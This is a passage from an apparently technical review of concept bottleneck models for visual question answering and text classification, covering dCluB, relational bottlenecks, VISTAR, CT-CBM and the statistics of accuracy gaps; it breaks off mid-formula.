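2. It checks that the rule gives the right answer to the example. If not, the language model gets the wrong answer and tries again.
3. It checks that all earlier examples still come out right.

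These checks are needed because a rule can be wrong. In one failed attempt, the rule for testing whether an object has a given attribute also required the object to be burnt. A person can spot such an error by reading the rule, but not by reading the weights of a neural network.

Eiter and colleagues deleted all the rules for one operation at a time and had a language model restore them from at most ten examples. Deleting the rules for selecting objects by class cut accuracy on GQA to 9.6%. Rules written by OpenAI's GPT-4o brought it back to 100%, but those written by Meta's Llama 3 raised it only to 32.2%. Averaged over the deleted operations, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reached 99.9% on GQA and 100% on CLEVR. The language models also wrote rules for operations that GQA lacks, such as checking whether one object is between two others. GPT-4o's rules for this check were about 97%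 accurate.

These experiments start from annotated scenes and programs, and the complete set of rules answers every question correctly by design. The near-perfect scores therefore show that language models can write f, which was already the most reliable part of these systems. Using a language model to write f doesn't reduce the perception errors that cause most of the lost accuracy on photographs.

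The full system that the GQA rules come from does start from photographs. It is described in *Declarative Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Models for Visual Question Answering Datasets* (2024), a forerunner of the work by Eiter and colleagues. Unlike the earlier systems, it first lists the concepts that the question involves. General-purpose vision models then search the image only for those, because they are too slow to describe everything in a photograph. For "Is the umpire to the left of the person wearing a helmet?", they search for umpires, people and helmets.

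It also removes the need for a fixed vocabulary, since the vision models accept concepts as ordinary words. The design is still a concept bottleneck because the answer depends on the image only through named values, but g now receives the question as well as the image. A model that searches for a helmet because the question mentions one may therefore report a helmet where there is only a cap, a risk that NS-VQA's table avoids.

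## Visual question answering through written visual clues

In the Dynamic Clue Bottleneck (dCluB) of Fu and colleagues, one model writes clues about the image for each new question, so a developer doesn't have to guess in advance what people will ask. A second model judges the possible answers from these clues. Each clue, such as "the plane is in the air", acts as a concept with the value "true". dCluB has no table of objects, program or fixed vocabulary.

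Both parts of dCluB's method appeared in earlier work. *Tell-and-Answer* answered questions from written descriptions of the image. *Check It Again* (2021) turned each candidate answer into a statement, for example that the picture contains a black bat, and had a model judge whether the image supported or contradicted it. dCluB keeps the judging step but gives the model text instead of the image, so a person can read the model's input.

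### Landing or taking off

Fu and colleagues show how the system answers "Is the plane landing or taking off?" for one photograph:

1. BLIP-2, which joins an image encoder to a language model, receives the photograph and the question. It writes that the plane is in the air and, twice in slightly different words, that its nose points up.
2. An end-to-end version of BLIP-2 supplies the candidate answers, "landing" and "taking off".
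3. The program merges the question with each candidate to get two statements, that the plane is landing and that it is taking off.
4. A version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters receives the clues and rates each statement from 1 (unlikely) to 9 (almost certainly true). Landing gets 1 and taking off gets 8.
5. The program returns the candidate with the higher rating, "taking off".

As a formula, the score of a candidate answer a is

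score(a) = entail(clues, statement(question, a))

where "entail" stands for Llama's rating. BLIP-2 is the concept predictor g, and Llama is the label predictor f.

The answer is right, but the clues don't quite establish it, because an airliner about to touch down is also in the air with its nose slightly raised. A crowdworker who described the same photograph added that the wheels were retracted, which is much better evidence. Llama's rating of 8 must rest partly on assumptions about planes that aren't in the output. Another example has the same problem. When asked whether some people are inside or outside, BLIP-2 wrote three clues that all mention a wall behind the people, and two of them mention that it is brick. Llama gave "outside" an 8 and "inside" a 1, although many rooms have brick walls too.

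The design works better when the clues contain all the information needed to reach the answer. One question asks whether someone with an eye for detail hung the signs in a picture. BLIP-2 generated the clues that the signs were crooked and not aligned, and Llama rated "no" at 9 and "yes" at 1. Anyone can check those clues against the picture and see how they lead to the answer.

### Training the clue writer

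No dataset of such clues existed, so Fu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write them for 1,736 questions. They chose questions that take some reasoning beyond recognising an object. The workers saw the image, the question and the correct answer, and usually wrote two to four clues that supported the answer without giving it away. For a picture of a party, one worker justified "birthday" over "holiday" by pointing to the number on the cake and the lack of holiday decorations. Fu and colleagues removed questions whose images also strongly supported a different answer. They used 1,143 questions for training, 302 for development and 291 for testing.

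Because 1,143 examples are few for a model of this size, Fu and colleagues first trained BLIP-2 on a larger set of clues made from an existing dataset, which pairs each question with simpler sub-questions and their answers. They rewrote these pairs as statements, so "Are the wheels up?" with the answer "yes" would become "The wheels are up." They call these statements low-quality clues. They then trained BLIP-2 on the crowdworkers' clues.

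When BLIP-2 trained on one clue at a time, it wrote clues that were nearly identical and began with the same words. Fu and colleagues therefore put all the clues for a question into each training example and repeated the example with the clues in a different order. The plane's nose and the wall still each appear more than once in the outputs above.

### Accuracy compared with BLIP-2

For the end-to-end comparison, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the same BLIP-2 model on the same questions to produce answers instead of clues. Llama was too slow to run on the full public benchmarks, so they drew 300 questions from VQA-v2, a standard collection of questions about photographs, and 300 from GQA.

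| Test questions | dCluB | End-to-end BLIP-2 | Difference (points) | dCluB as a share of BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own test set (291) | 74.8% | 71.48% | +3.3 | 104.64% |
| VQA-v2 (300) | 57.78% | 58.11% | −0.3 | 99.43% |
| GQA (300) | 40.00% | 42.00% | −2.0 | 95.24% |

The paper's abstract reports the first result as a 4.64% improvement. This is a relative gain, equal to 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, or about ten questions. The loss is one question on VQA-v2 and six on GQA, so all three differences could be due to chance.

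The comparison is also uneven because dCluB uses Llama, a 70-billion-parameter language model, while the BLIP-2 baseline has only its own 3-billion-parameter language model. If the bottleneck loses information and Llama reasons better than BLIP-2, the two effects could cancel out. That would also explain why dCluB does best on its own test set, where the questions need more reasoning and people have already shown that written clues can support the answers. Isolating the effect of the bottleneck would require comparing dCluB with an end-to-end model whose language model is as strong as Llama.

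The baseline is also weak in absolute terms. BLIP-2 scores 42% on GQA, about what a model trained on that dataset scores from the questions alone. BLIP-2 wasn't trained on GQA, so the comparison isn't strict, but dCluB's 40% is not evidence that the clues capture much of what is in a photograph.

Fu and colleagues also tried the method with LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal model that they prompted for clues without training it to write them. The method kept about 95% of LLaVA's own end-to-end accuracy. They conclude that replacing the trained clue writer would make the system 9.98% worse. That figure seems to be the difference between the trained clue writer's 104.64% and the corresponding percentage for LLaVA. The two percentages have different baselines, so their difference doesn't measure how much better the trained clues are.

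### Where the clues go wrong

The errors are easier to study than those of an end-to-end model because each one leaves a written record. Fu and colleagues examined the wrong answers on their development set and found three common sources of error: fine attributes of an object, the object's state, and details in a small region of the image. The table gives two examples of each, in that order, with the clues shortened.

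| Question | Clues from dCluB | Clues from a person | dCluB's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the cake been cut yet? | The couple is cutting the cake and holding a knife | The cake has no cut marks and the knife is clean | Yes | No |
| Is this a right or a left hand? | The hand is on the right side; it is on the left side | The thumb is on the left when the palm faces the viewer | Right | Left |
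| How long is the woman's hair? | Her hair is long; her hair is short | It ends above her shoulders | Medium | Short |
| Is the bread sliced thinly? | It is sliced thinly; it is thick | It is thicker than the meat | Yes | No |
| Can this man get into his car? | He is standing next to his car | There is ice on the car and he has a blow dryer | Yes | No |
| Is the stove gas or electric? | It is electric; it is gas; it has a gas burner | There are no burners | Gas | Electric |

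In four of the six cases, the clues contradict each other. The design allows this because BLIP-2 writes free text and no later step checks whether the statements can all be true. A model that had to fill in a single value for "hair length" couldn't answer both "long" and "short", though its answer could still be wrong.

For the hair and the hand, Llama rated both of the candidates shown at 1, apparently finding no support for either, yet the system still answered "medium" and "right". When ratings are tied, the program probably returns whichever candidate comes first on the shortlist, which the end-to-end model produces. The clues therefore probably don't explain why the system said "medium".

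Fu and colleagues also observed that the clues sometimes state the answer. They print nine randomly chosen examples from the development set, and in four of them a clue states the answer or one of the possible answers. Asked whether a cat is sitting at a window or a door, BLIP-2 wrote that it is sitting at a window. Asked whether a giraffe lives in the wild, it wrote that the giraffes are in the wild. For a cake that might be meant for a girl or a boy, it wrote both. When a clue states the answer, BLIP-2 has already answered the question inside g, where nobody can follow its reasoning, and Llama only has to copy the result.

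Fu and colleagues mainly measured the accuracy of the final answers and did not evaluate the clues in depth, so it is unknown how often the clues are true. A correct answer doesn't show that the clues were true, since Llama can reach it from a false clue or with little help from the clues.

### Whether the answer rests on the clues alone

Fu and colleagues write that the final prediction is based entirely on the explanations. Llama never receives the image, but information from it can still reach Llama through the shortlist, because the end-to-end model chooses the candidates after processing the whole image. If that model identifies a photograph as a beach with high confidence, the shortlist may contain little else that fits the question, and almost any set of clues would lead to "beach".

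The shortlist also makes the results on VQA-v2 hard to interpret. A judge that ignored the clues and always returned the first candidate would score about the same as the end-to-end model, which scored 58.11%. dCluB scored 57.78%, which could mean either that the clues successfully replaced the end-to-end model's reasoning or that they hardly mattered. Fu and colleagues don't report how many questions the two systems answered differently, which would help to distinguish these explanations. They also don't report how often the shortlist contains the correct answer, which sets the highest score dCluB could reach.

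Fu and colleagues accept the usual condition that f stay simple, but their judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, doesn't meet it. The model returns a rating without showing which clue mattered, and it uses its own knowledge on every question. Asked the colour of a banana, it will probably favour "yellow" whatever the clues contain.

Two simple controls would measure these effects:

- Llama rates the same candidates with no clues. The accuracy that remains comes from the shortlist and from Llama's general knowledge.
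- Llama rates the same candidates with clues that BLIP-2 wrote for another image. If accuracy barely falls, the content of the clues has little influence.

VQA-v2 suits the second control because it pairs many questions with two similar photographs that have different answers. Swapping the clues within a pair should therefore swap the answers. A third run could replace the shortlist with one that doesn't depend on the image, such as the most common answers to questions of that type. Fu and colleagues report none of these tests, and no one else seems to have published them for dCluB, so the accuracy figures can't yet show how much the answers depend on the clues.

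### Irrelevant clues in a related system

*Relational Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2026) provides a version of the second control for a similar design. It uses a single multimodal model for both steps, without further training. The model first receives the image and the question, and writes up to five relations, each with a subject, a predicate, an object and an importance score between 0 and 1. It then answers the question from the relations, without the image. On GQA there is no shortlist, so the answering step can't get information from one either.

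To make the contribution of each relation visible, the model considers them separately. For each relation it computes how probable every possible next word of the answer is, and the program multiplies the results:

P(word) ∝ P(word | relation 1)^w₁ × P(word | relation 2)^w₂ × …

The weights w are the importance scores, rescaled to add up to 1. One GQA question asks what type of food is on the plate near the fork. The model wrote that a pancake is near the fork (importance 0.95), has butter on top (0.85) and is on the plate (0.9), which gives weights of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.33. Suppose the three relations give the word "pancake" probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, and "butter" 0.1, 0.4 and 0.05. The products are 0.65 for "pancake" and 0.12 for "butter", so the system answers "pancake". A word needs support from all the relations, because one very low probability greatly lowers the product.

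The weights in this example are almost equal, and after rescaling no relation can count more than about 2.7 times as much as another. The relations also contain the answer, as many of dCluB's clues do. For questions about what something is, it is hard to describe the relevant part of the image without naming the thing.

As a control, Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced the model's own text with text written by Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. In one run they used the text Gemini had written for the question, and in the other they used one of Gemini's texts chosen at random. They also compared their system with two others built on the same models. One answers from a list of separate concepts without the image, and the other writes out its reasoning and can still use the image when it answers. The table gives accuracy on GQA.

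| Model and what it answers from | Own text | Gemini's text | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, relations only | 55.0% | 59.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, concepts only | 46.7% | 48.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning and image | 52.0% | 55.7% | 26.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, relations only | 48.0% | 48.8% | 11.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, concepts only | 45.8% | 47.0% | 21.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning and image | 54.6% | 56.8% | 32.6% |

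The steep drop with random relations shows that the answers depend on the text. Yamaguchi and Nishida take it as confirmation that they depend strictly on the text, but the drop can't prove that they depend on nothing else. With Qwen3-VL, accuracy also halves in the system that has the image, so irrelevant text can mislead a model even when better evidence is available. The program rules out a side channel in the relational system by withholding the image.

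Given concepts that have nothing to do with the question, Qwen3-VL still answers 24% of the questions correctly, presumably from general knowledge and luck. That figure would be higher in dCluB, where the shortlist would still come from the right image. Yamaguchi and Nishida don't report a run without clues, which would measure how well the model answers from the question alone, with no false clues to distract it.

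They do report accuracy on several other benchmarks. The same model answers both directly and through relations, so differences between models don't affect the accuracy gap. TextVQA has questions about writing in images, MME has yes-or-no questions, and MMMU and the harder MMMU-Pro have exam-style questions from many subjects. The figures are percentage points lost by answering through relations, and a negative number is a gain.

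| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma3-12B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 5.8 | 26.8 | 13.4 |
| TextVQA | 9.6 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| MME | 20.3 | 20.1 | 15.9 |
| MMMU | 4.2 | −6.2 | 9.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 8.2 | −2.5 | 6.9 |

These gaps are much larger than dCluB's, and a strong judge doesn't obscure them, because the same model answers in both cases. Some of the loss on GQA may come from wording, since only exact matches with the reference answer count. Gemma gains on the exam questions, but it gains about as much when it writes out its reasoning and keeps the image, so the benefit probably comes from writing before it answers.

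With Gemini's relations, Qwen3-VL reaches 59.3% on GQA, only 1.4 points below its direct answers, so most of its loss comes from how well it describes the image. InternVL gains less than a point from the better relations and remains 12.6 points below its direct answers, so it seems to have difficulty answering from relations at all. The multiplication may be part of the problem. In a test on 100 GQA questions, Qwen3-VL scored 53% with the formula above and 59% when it received all the relations together, still without the image. The difference is only six questions, but it suggests that using a formula that shows the weight of each relation lowers accuracy.

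Yamaguchi and Nishida also had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini grade the relations from 1 to 5, and the relations scored much higher than the lists of concepts. One of the grades is for "faithfulness", meaning how accurately the text describes the image. The prompt they print has places for the question, the answer and the relations but none for the image. If GPT-5-mini was not given the image, this grade could measure only whether the relations sounded plausible.

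### Keeping the answer out of the text

Clues that state the answer make a written bottleneck much less useful. Cagliyan and colleagues address the equivalent problem in image classification by censoring captions. A multimodal model, prompted to describe visible attributes and avoid names, writes several captions for each image, usually five. A program then replaces the names of classes and broader groups with a neutral phrase such as "the object". RoBERTa learns to predict the class from each censored caption, and the program averages its scores across the image's captions.

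This method is 76.9% accurate on 200 bird species, while the two strongest bottleneck models it was compared with, which compute concepts from image features, reach 84.3% and 86.7%. On 101 kinds of food it reaches 93.7%, slightly above the 92.6% of the better image-based system. A written description probably loses less information about a dish than about the small differences between two sparrows.

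Cagliyan and colleagues also tested whether the captions control the classifier's predictions. They took images from the 20 classes the classifier got wrong most often and added to each caption the phrase most typical of the correct class. Accuracy on the birds rose from 41.7% to 55.5%, with similar gains on two other datasets. The classifier evidently responds to the captions, but the test is lenient because the program picked phrases for their known effect on the classifier, and picking the right one required knowing the correct class.

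They call the design leakage-free because the classifier receives only text, but censored text can still contain hints that the censor misses. They have not applied the design to question answering, and the censoring would be hard to transfer. A program could delete "window" and "door" from the clues about the cat, but the answer to the question about the giraffe is "yes", and a list of forbidden words would not remove the clue that reveals it.

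*Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) describes a more flexible approach. A language model without access to the image asks questions about it one at a time, and a multimodal model answers them briefly. The multimodal model receives only the image and the current query, not the user's original question, which lowers the risk that it will report what that question suggests. It answers six categories of perceptual questions and rejects any query that calls for high-level inference. For the photograph of the plane, the language model could ask whether the wheels are down, but the multimodal model should reject a query about whether the plane is taking off. Much depends on how the multimodal model separates perception from inference. One of the clues in Fu and colleagues' illustration of the airplane question is that the plane is moving away from the ground, which could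 pass for perception but is almost the definition of taking off.

Even if a description never gives away the answer, it may still omit information from the image. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026) compares solvers to measure this for diagrams. One solver receives the diagram, and another receives only a text version, either a model's description or a correct one. Comparing results from the two text versions separates errors of description from errors of reasoning, much as the true scene graphs do for GQA.

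### Steps and regions without a written bottleneck

Some systems produce explanations that look similar but leave the image available when the model answers. *Visually Interpretable Subtask Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (Cheng, Goel and Bilen, 2025) introduced VISTAR, which writes out steps like those of a GQA program. To answer whether there are coffee tables to the right of the grey rug, it selects the rug, checks that it is grey, looks for a coffee table to its right, finds none and answers "no". At each step it gives an intermediate result and, if the result is an object, the coordinates of a box around it.

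VISTAR, a fine-tuned version of the multimodal model NVILA-8B, writes these steps and the answer as one continuous text, without a separate program to carry out the steps. To create training examples, Cheng and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model GQA questions, each with its program, scene graph and correct answer, and the model filled in the intermediate results. They discarded examples whose last step didn't match the correct answer and trained VISTAR on 249,000 of the rest.

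VISTAR scores 65.1% on GQA, compared with 64.0% for the original NVILA. On 10,000 questions from CRIC, a dataset VISTAR had not trained on, it scores 61.1%, compared with 60.8% for NVILA. VISTAR can use the whole image at every step, so it has no bottleneck that could lower its accuracy. Its small gain on GQA may come from the additional training on GQA questions.

Cheng and colleagues had people check about 300 outputs. When the final answer was right, the steps and their results were entirely correct in 85.2% of cases, which they call high consistency. Some of the mistakes in the other cases were harmless, such as calling a table a nightstand. In others, VISTAR reversed a relation, looking for something wearing the girl instead of something the girl was wearing, and still answered correctly. A program that carried out that step literally would have failed, so VISTAR probably got the answer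 from the image without relying on the step. Correcting such a step by hand therefore might not change the answer.

VISTAR also depends on GQA's list of operations, which has none for reading text. Cheng and colleagues report that VISTAR does poorly on questions about writing in images. dCluB's free-form clues are not limited to such a list, at least in principle.

*ProtoVQA* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) restricts the use of the image more than VISTAR does, but its intermediate concepts have no names. The model turns the question into ten prototypes, each a group of three vectors. It compares these with small square patches of the image and picks the best matches, requiring the three patches for each prototype to lie close together. A final layer combines the vectors of the chosen patches with each possible answer and selects an answer.

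Unlike the concepts in the other systems, a prototype has no name and no value that a person could check. The model builds it from a few consecutive word fragments of the question, so it doesn't stand for the same property from one question to the next. The output is a set of boxes on the image. When the question asks which item can be used for communication, the boxes lie on a relevant object, a telephone, but like an attention map, they don't show what the model inferred from those patches. The patch vectors also come from a network that mixes information from across the image, so the vector for a patch on the telephone can carry information about the rest of the room.

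On Visual7W, which has four possible answers per question, ProtoVQA scores 70.23%. The best end-to-end model in the comparison, Bi-CMA, scores 73.07%, or 70.53% if its image encoder isn't fine-tuned. Diao and colleagues also measured how often the chosen patches overlap sufficiently with the region that annotators marked as evidence. On the more favourable of their two scores, ProtoVQA's patches did so for 41% of questions, compared with 25% for Bi-CMA.

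## How large the accuracy gap is and what causes it

The accuracy gap is an end-to-end model's accuracy minus a concept bottleneck's accuracy on the same test, in percentage points. A gap of 5 means the bottleneck gets five more questions in a hundred wrong, and a negative gap means the bottleneck is more accurate.

The size of the accuracy gap depends heavily on which end-to-end model is used for comparison. In tests by Ludan and colleagues, TBM classified 46.4% of patents correctly, which was 14.0 points below fine-tuned GPT-3.5, 1.0 point below prompted GPT-4 and 0.2 points above BERT.

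A matched comparison uses the same underlying network (the backbone) and the same training data for both models, so it measures the accuracy lost because of the bottleneck itself. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, where they build each bottleneck on top of a finished classifier and compare it with that classifier. A comparison with the best available system instead measures how much accuracy a user loses by choosing a model with readable decisions, whatever the reason for the loss.

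The gap can reverse when training data is scarce. Yang and colleagues compared their concept bottleneck for image classification with a linear probe, which is a single weighted sum per class fitted to a frozen network's output. With one training image per class, the bottleneck was 11.7% more accurate. With more images, the two were comparable. The bottleneck probably did better with one image because its concepts, which a language model wrote, supply knowledge about each class that a single photograph can't.

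### Gaps by type of task

The table lists the accuracy gaps from the experiments on text and questions about images. "Data only" means both models learned from the same examples but have different backbones.

| Task | Bottleneck | End-to-end model | Matched? | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (3 datasets) | TBM | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Data only | 0.4 |
| Other text tasks (6 datasets) | TBM | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Data only | 7.8 |
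| News topics | CB-LLM, without correction | RoBERTa-base | Yes | 5.0 |
| News topics | CB-LLM, corrected with class labels | RoBERTa-base | Yes | 0.6 |
| Medical abstracts | CT-CBM | BERT | Yes | 6.0 |
| Computer-generated solids (CLEVR) | NS-VQA | MAC | No | −0.9 |
| Photographs (GQA) | Table of 1,935 concept scores | LXMERT | No | 4.0 |
| Photographs (GQA) | dCluB | BLIP-2 | Except for the judge | 2.0 |
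| Photographs (GQA) | Written relations | The same three models, answering directly | Yes | 5.8 to 26.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (MME) | Written relations | The same three models, answering directly | Yes | 15.9 to 20.3 |

The accuracy gap is small when a short list of concepts covers nearly everything the label depends on. This is roughly true of opinions in a review, and it is true by design in CLEVR, where questions can only be about shapes, colours, materials, sizes and positions. The gap is large when a few sentences replace a photograph.

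A small gap is not necessarily a success. In the two CB-LLM rows, most of the gap disappears only with the help of the class labels. Some of the other small gaps may also come from leakage.

### How far the comparison models have moved

On GQA, end-to-end accuracy has risen little. The Neural State Machine scored 63.2% in 2019. In 2025, the multimodal model NVILA-8B scored 64.0%, and VISTAR, a fine-tuned version of it, scored 65.1%. The tests may not have used exactly the same questions. GQA accepts only exact answers, which probably lowers the scores, but people score 89.3%, so all three models could still improve.

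For systems that were originally compared with weak models, the gap still looks larger against newer models. The table of concept scores trails LXMERT by 4 points but VISTAR by almost 9. dCluB's 40% on its sample of 300 questions is 2 points below BLIP-2's score but 24 points below NVILA's.

For text, the accuracy gap depends more on the amount of training data than on the year. On AG News, BERT reached 90.4% with the 250 training texts that TBM had, and 91.0% with 4,000 texts in the 2025 experiments of Bhan and colleagues. DeBERTa-large, which is more than three times the size of BERT, reached 92.0% on the same 4,000. RoBERTa-base reaches about 95% after ordinary fine-tuning on far more data, and TBM's 86.0% would be about 9 points below that. On DBpedia, end-to-end models score 99.4%, so the gap there is very small unless a bottleneck model does very badly.

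### How much of the gap could be chance

A test uses a sample of questions, and a different sample would give a different score. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a system that gets 58% of 300 questions right, this is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 300) = 0.0285, or 2.85 points. The gap between two systems has a larger error, because both scores vary:

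standard error of the gap = √(error₁² + error₂²)

When two systems both score near 58%, the standard error of the gap between them is about 4 points. By the usual convention, a gap has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Comparison | Test size | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dCluB and BLIP-2, VQA-v2 | 300 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
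| dCluB and BLIP-2, GQA | 300 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| dCluB and BLIP-2, own test set | 291 | −3.3 | 3.7 | −0.9 |
| TBM and DeBERTa, AG News | 250 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| TBM and GPT-3.5, patents | 500 | 14.0 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| TBM and GPT-3.5, fake news | 241 | 19.5 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| CT-CBM and BERT, medical abstracts | 2,888 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.7 |

The test sizes for patents and fake news are inferred from the reported scores. Ludan and colleagues used 250 test texts for each dataset, with a few exceptions, and these two datasets must be among the exceptions. For example, BERT's score of 0.462 on patents would mean 115.5 correct answers out of 250. All the patent scores fit a test of 500 texts, and all the fake-news scores fit 241 or 298. The conclusion doesn't depend on the inferred sizes, because the gap would be more than three standard errors even with 250 patents.

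The gaps on patents, fake news and medical abstracts are therefore real, but the gap on AG News is doubtful. None of dCluB's three results is reliably different from BLIP-2's. The two systems could still differ in accuracy, because a test of 300 questions could easily miss a true gap of 5 points.

Because both systems answer the same questions, a paired test would be more likely to detect a real difference from the same data. It counts only the questions that exactly one system got right, since the others don't help to rank the two. dCluB got six fewer questions right than BLIP-2 on GQA. That difference would just pass the usual 5% significance standard if BLIP-2 alone was right on six questions and dCluB alone on none, but it would not pass if the split was seven to one.

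On AG News, TBM got 35 texts wrong and DeBERTa 22. This gap would be statistically significant in a paired test if both systems got at least a dozen of the same texts wrong, which is plausible because some news stories fit two categories. The test requires each system's answer for each text, which average scores don't include.

None of these calculations accounts for randomness in building the bottleneck, which made TBM's error on restaurant reviews vary widely from run to run.

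### Incomplete lists

A list of concepts is complete for a task if the true concept values contain everything in the input that bears on the label. In symbols,

P(label | true concept values) = P(label | input)

for every input. An incomplete list can give inputs with different labels the same concept values, as in the example of the two restaurant reviews that differed only on menu variety. The best any label predictor can then do is to choose the most common label for each combination of values. Suppose a list for restaurant reviews contains only food and service, and 100 invented reviews fall into three groups:

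| Food | Service | Reviews | Favourable | Unfavourable | Most that any f can get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 50 | 48 | 2 | 48 |
| Good | Bad | 30 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Bad | Either | 20 | 1 | 19 | 19 |

No label predictor can classify more than 48 + 18 + 19 = 85 of these reviews correctly. If adding the concept "value for money" splits the middle group into 16 reviews that mention good value (15 favourable) and 14 that mention poor value (11 unfavourable), the maximum for that group rises from 18 to 15 + 11 = 26, and the total rises to 93.

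On a fixed set of texts, adding a concept cannot lower this accuracy ceiling, even if the concept is useless. Thirty yes-or-no concepts allow more than a billion combinations, so 250 training texts could easily each have a different combination. The ceiling would then be 100% whatever the concepts were. A developer therefore has to judge completeness on new texts.

A further difficulty is that true concept values are usually unavailable. CT-CBM, short for Complete Textual Concept Bottleneck Model, is a method by Bhan and colleagues that approximates completeness by comparing accuracies. It starts from a language model that has already learned to classify the texts, and leaves that model unchanged:

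1. **Candidates.** Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from Google, lists the topics of each text in a few words. A program groups similar topics and has Gemma name each group. "Demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature", for example, both go under "supernatural entities".
2. **Scores.** For each candidate, the program averages the classifier's internal vectors over texts with the concept and over texts without it. The difference between the averages is a direction that stands for the concept. A candidate scores well if this direction matters to the classifier's decisions and also separates texts with the concept from those without it. The program multiplies the two scores, so a concept that fails on either count ranks low.
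3. **First list.** The program picks high-scoring concepts until at least 99% of the training texts have one or more of them. It draws them from different clusters of concepts that tend to occur together, to avoid near-duplicates.
4. **Training and stopping.** The program trains one bottleneck that uses only the concepts, and another that also has a side channel from the classifier's vectors to the label. If the side channel makes little difference, the list is good enough. Otherwise the program adds more concepts and repeats the step.

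The side channel that other designs keep for its accuracy serves here as a measuring instrument, and the program removes it at the end. With the setting used in the experiments, the search stops when

accuracy with concepts only ≥ 0.95 × accuracy with concepts and side channel

"Complete" is a generous name for this. If the version with the side channel scores 90%, the rule accepts a list that scores 85.5%.

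The results below are for bottlenecks built on BERT, except the last column, which gives the gap for DeBERTa-large. Ledgar is a collection of contract clauses, and the task in the movie dataset is to predict a film's genre from its synopsis. The earlier methods are C3M and CB-LLM.

| Dataset | BERT | CT-CBM | Gap | Concepts in CT-CBM | Concepts in earlier methods | Gap with DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
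| AG News | 91.0% | 90.6% | 0.4 | 12 | 41 | 0.4 |
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.5% | −0.1 | 18 | 63 | −0.1 |
| Ledgar | 95.6% | 96.1% | −0.5 | 13 | 78 | −0.9 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 6.0 | 15 | 57 | 2.6 |
| Movie genres | 91.7% | 92.7% | −1.0 | 14 | 68 | 0.3 |

On four of the five datasets, between 12 and 19 concepts are enough to match the original classifier. Earlier methods use longer lists but are generally no more accurate, so their lists seem to contain many redundant concepts. Choosing concepts from different clusters helps keep the list short. Without that step, the list grows from 12 concepts to 19 for AG News and from 14 to 24 for movies, with about the same accuracy.

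The medical abstracts are the exception, and a longer list of concepts doesn't help. C3M uses 57 concepts and gets the same 56.7% accuracy. CT-CBM's rule could stop adding concepts at that point because it compares the list with the version that has a side channel, not with BERT itself. The bottleneck keeps only 90% of BERT's accuracy. The candidate concepts may not include what distinguishes the medical categories. But the gap is less than half as large with DeBERTa, which also detects the concepts better (an F1 score of 76.5, against 62.3 for BERT). Part of BERT's gap therefore probably comes from wrong concept values.

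These results also depend on concept labels that take many requests to produce. To compare the methods on equal terms, Bhan and colleagues trained CT-CBM on labels made by C3M's procedure, which needs a separate request for each concept in each text. CT-CBM's own procedure needs one request per text. With labels from that procedure, the AG News bottleneck scored 91.1%, slightly higher than with C3M's labels, but its F1 score for detecting concepts fell from 74.5 to 52.1.

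If a model recognises its concepts much less reliably but classifies just as well, the concept values probably carry information about the label that the concept names don't cover. The stopping rule can't detect this because it measures only label accuracy. An example from Bhan and colleagues suggests the same problem. When they changed "Pfizer" to "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" to "AI" in a business story, the label changed to science and technology. The concept behind the change was "Security and identification methods", which has little to do with either version of the story.

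CT-CBM has to train a model each time it tests a list. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a check that comes before training, though only for image classification. It uses a vision-language model, which turns images and texts into comparable vectors, to score how well each concept matches an image. The program turns the 100 highest scores into probabilities and computes their entropy:

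H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

The entropy is highest, at log 100 ≈ 4.61, when all 100 concepts match equally well, and lower when a few stand out. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, concepts that GPT-3 wrote for the categories have an average entropy of 3.66. Terms from an article on Roman law average 4.50, and random strings of letters average 4.57.

The check can expose an irrelevant list, but it doesn't test whether a list is complete. If a list had one concept for dogs and the rest for unrelated animals, the dog concept would stand out in every picture of a dog. The entropy would be low even though the list couldn't distinguish one breed from another. Good and bad lists can also have similar entropies. On bird photographs, the average is 4.31 for attributes that people had annotated and 4.49 for the Roman law terms.

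### Concepts that work only in combination

A complete list of concepts can still lead to wrong answers if the label predictor can't combine them in the right way, as with news claims whose truth depends on their date. For example, Olaf Scholz succeeded Angela Merkel as German chancellor in December 2021, so whether an article names the right chancellor depends on when it was published.

| Chancellor named (a) | Year of the article (d) | The claim is |
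|---|---|---|
| Merkel (+1) | 2020 (+1) | True |
| Merkel (+1) | 2022 (−1) | False |
| Scholz (−1) | 2020 (+1) | False |
| Scholz (−1) | 2022 (−1) | True |

The two concepts settle the label in every case, so the list is complete. Logicians call this pattern an exclusive or: changing either concept alone reverses the answer. A weighted sum predicts "true" if

b + w₁a + w₂d > 0

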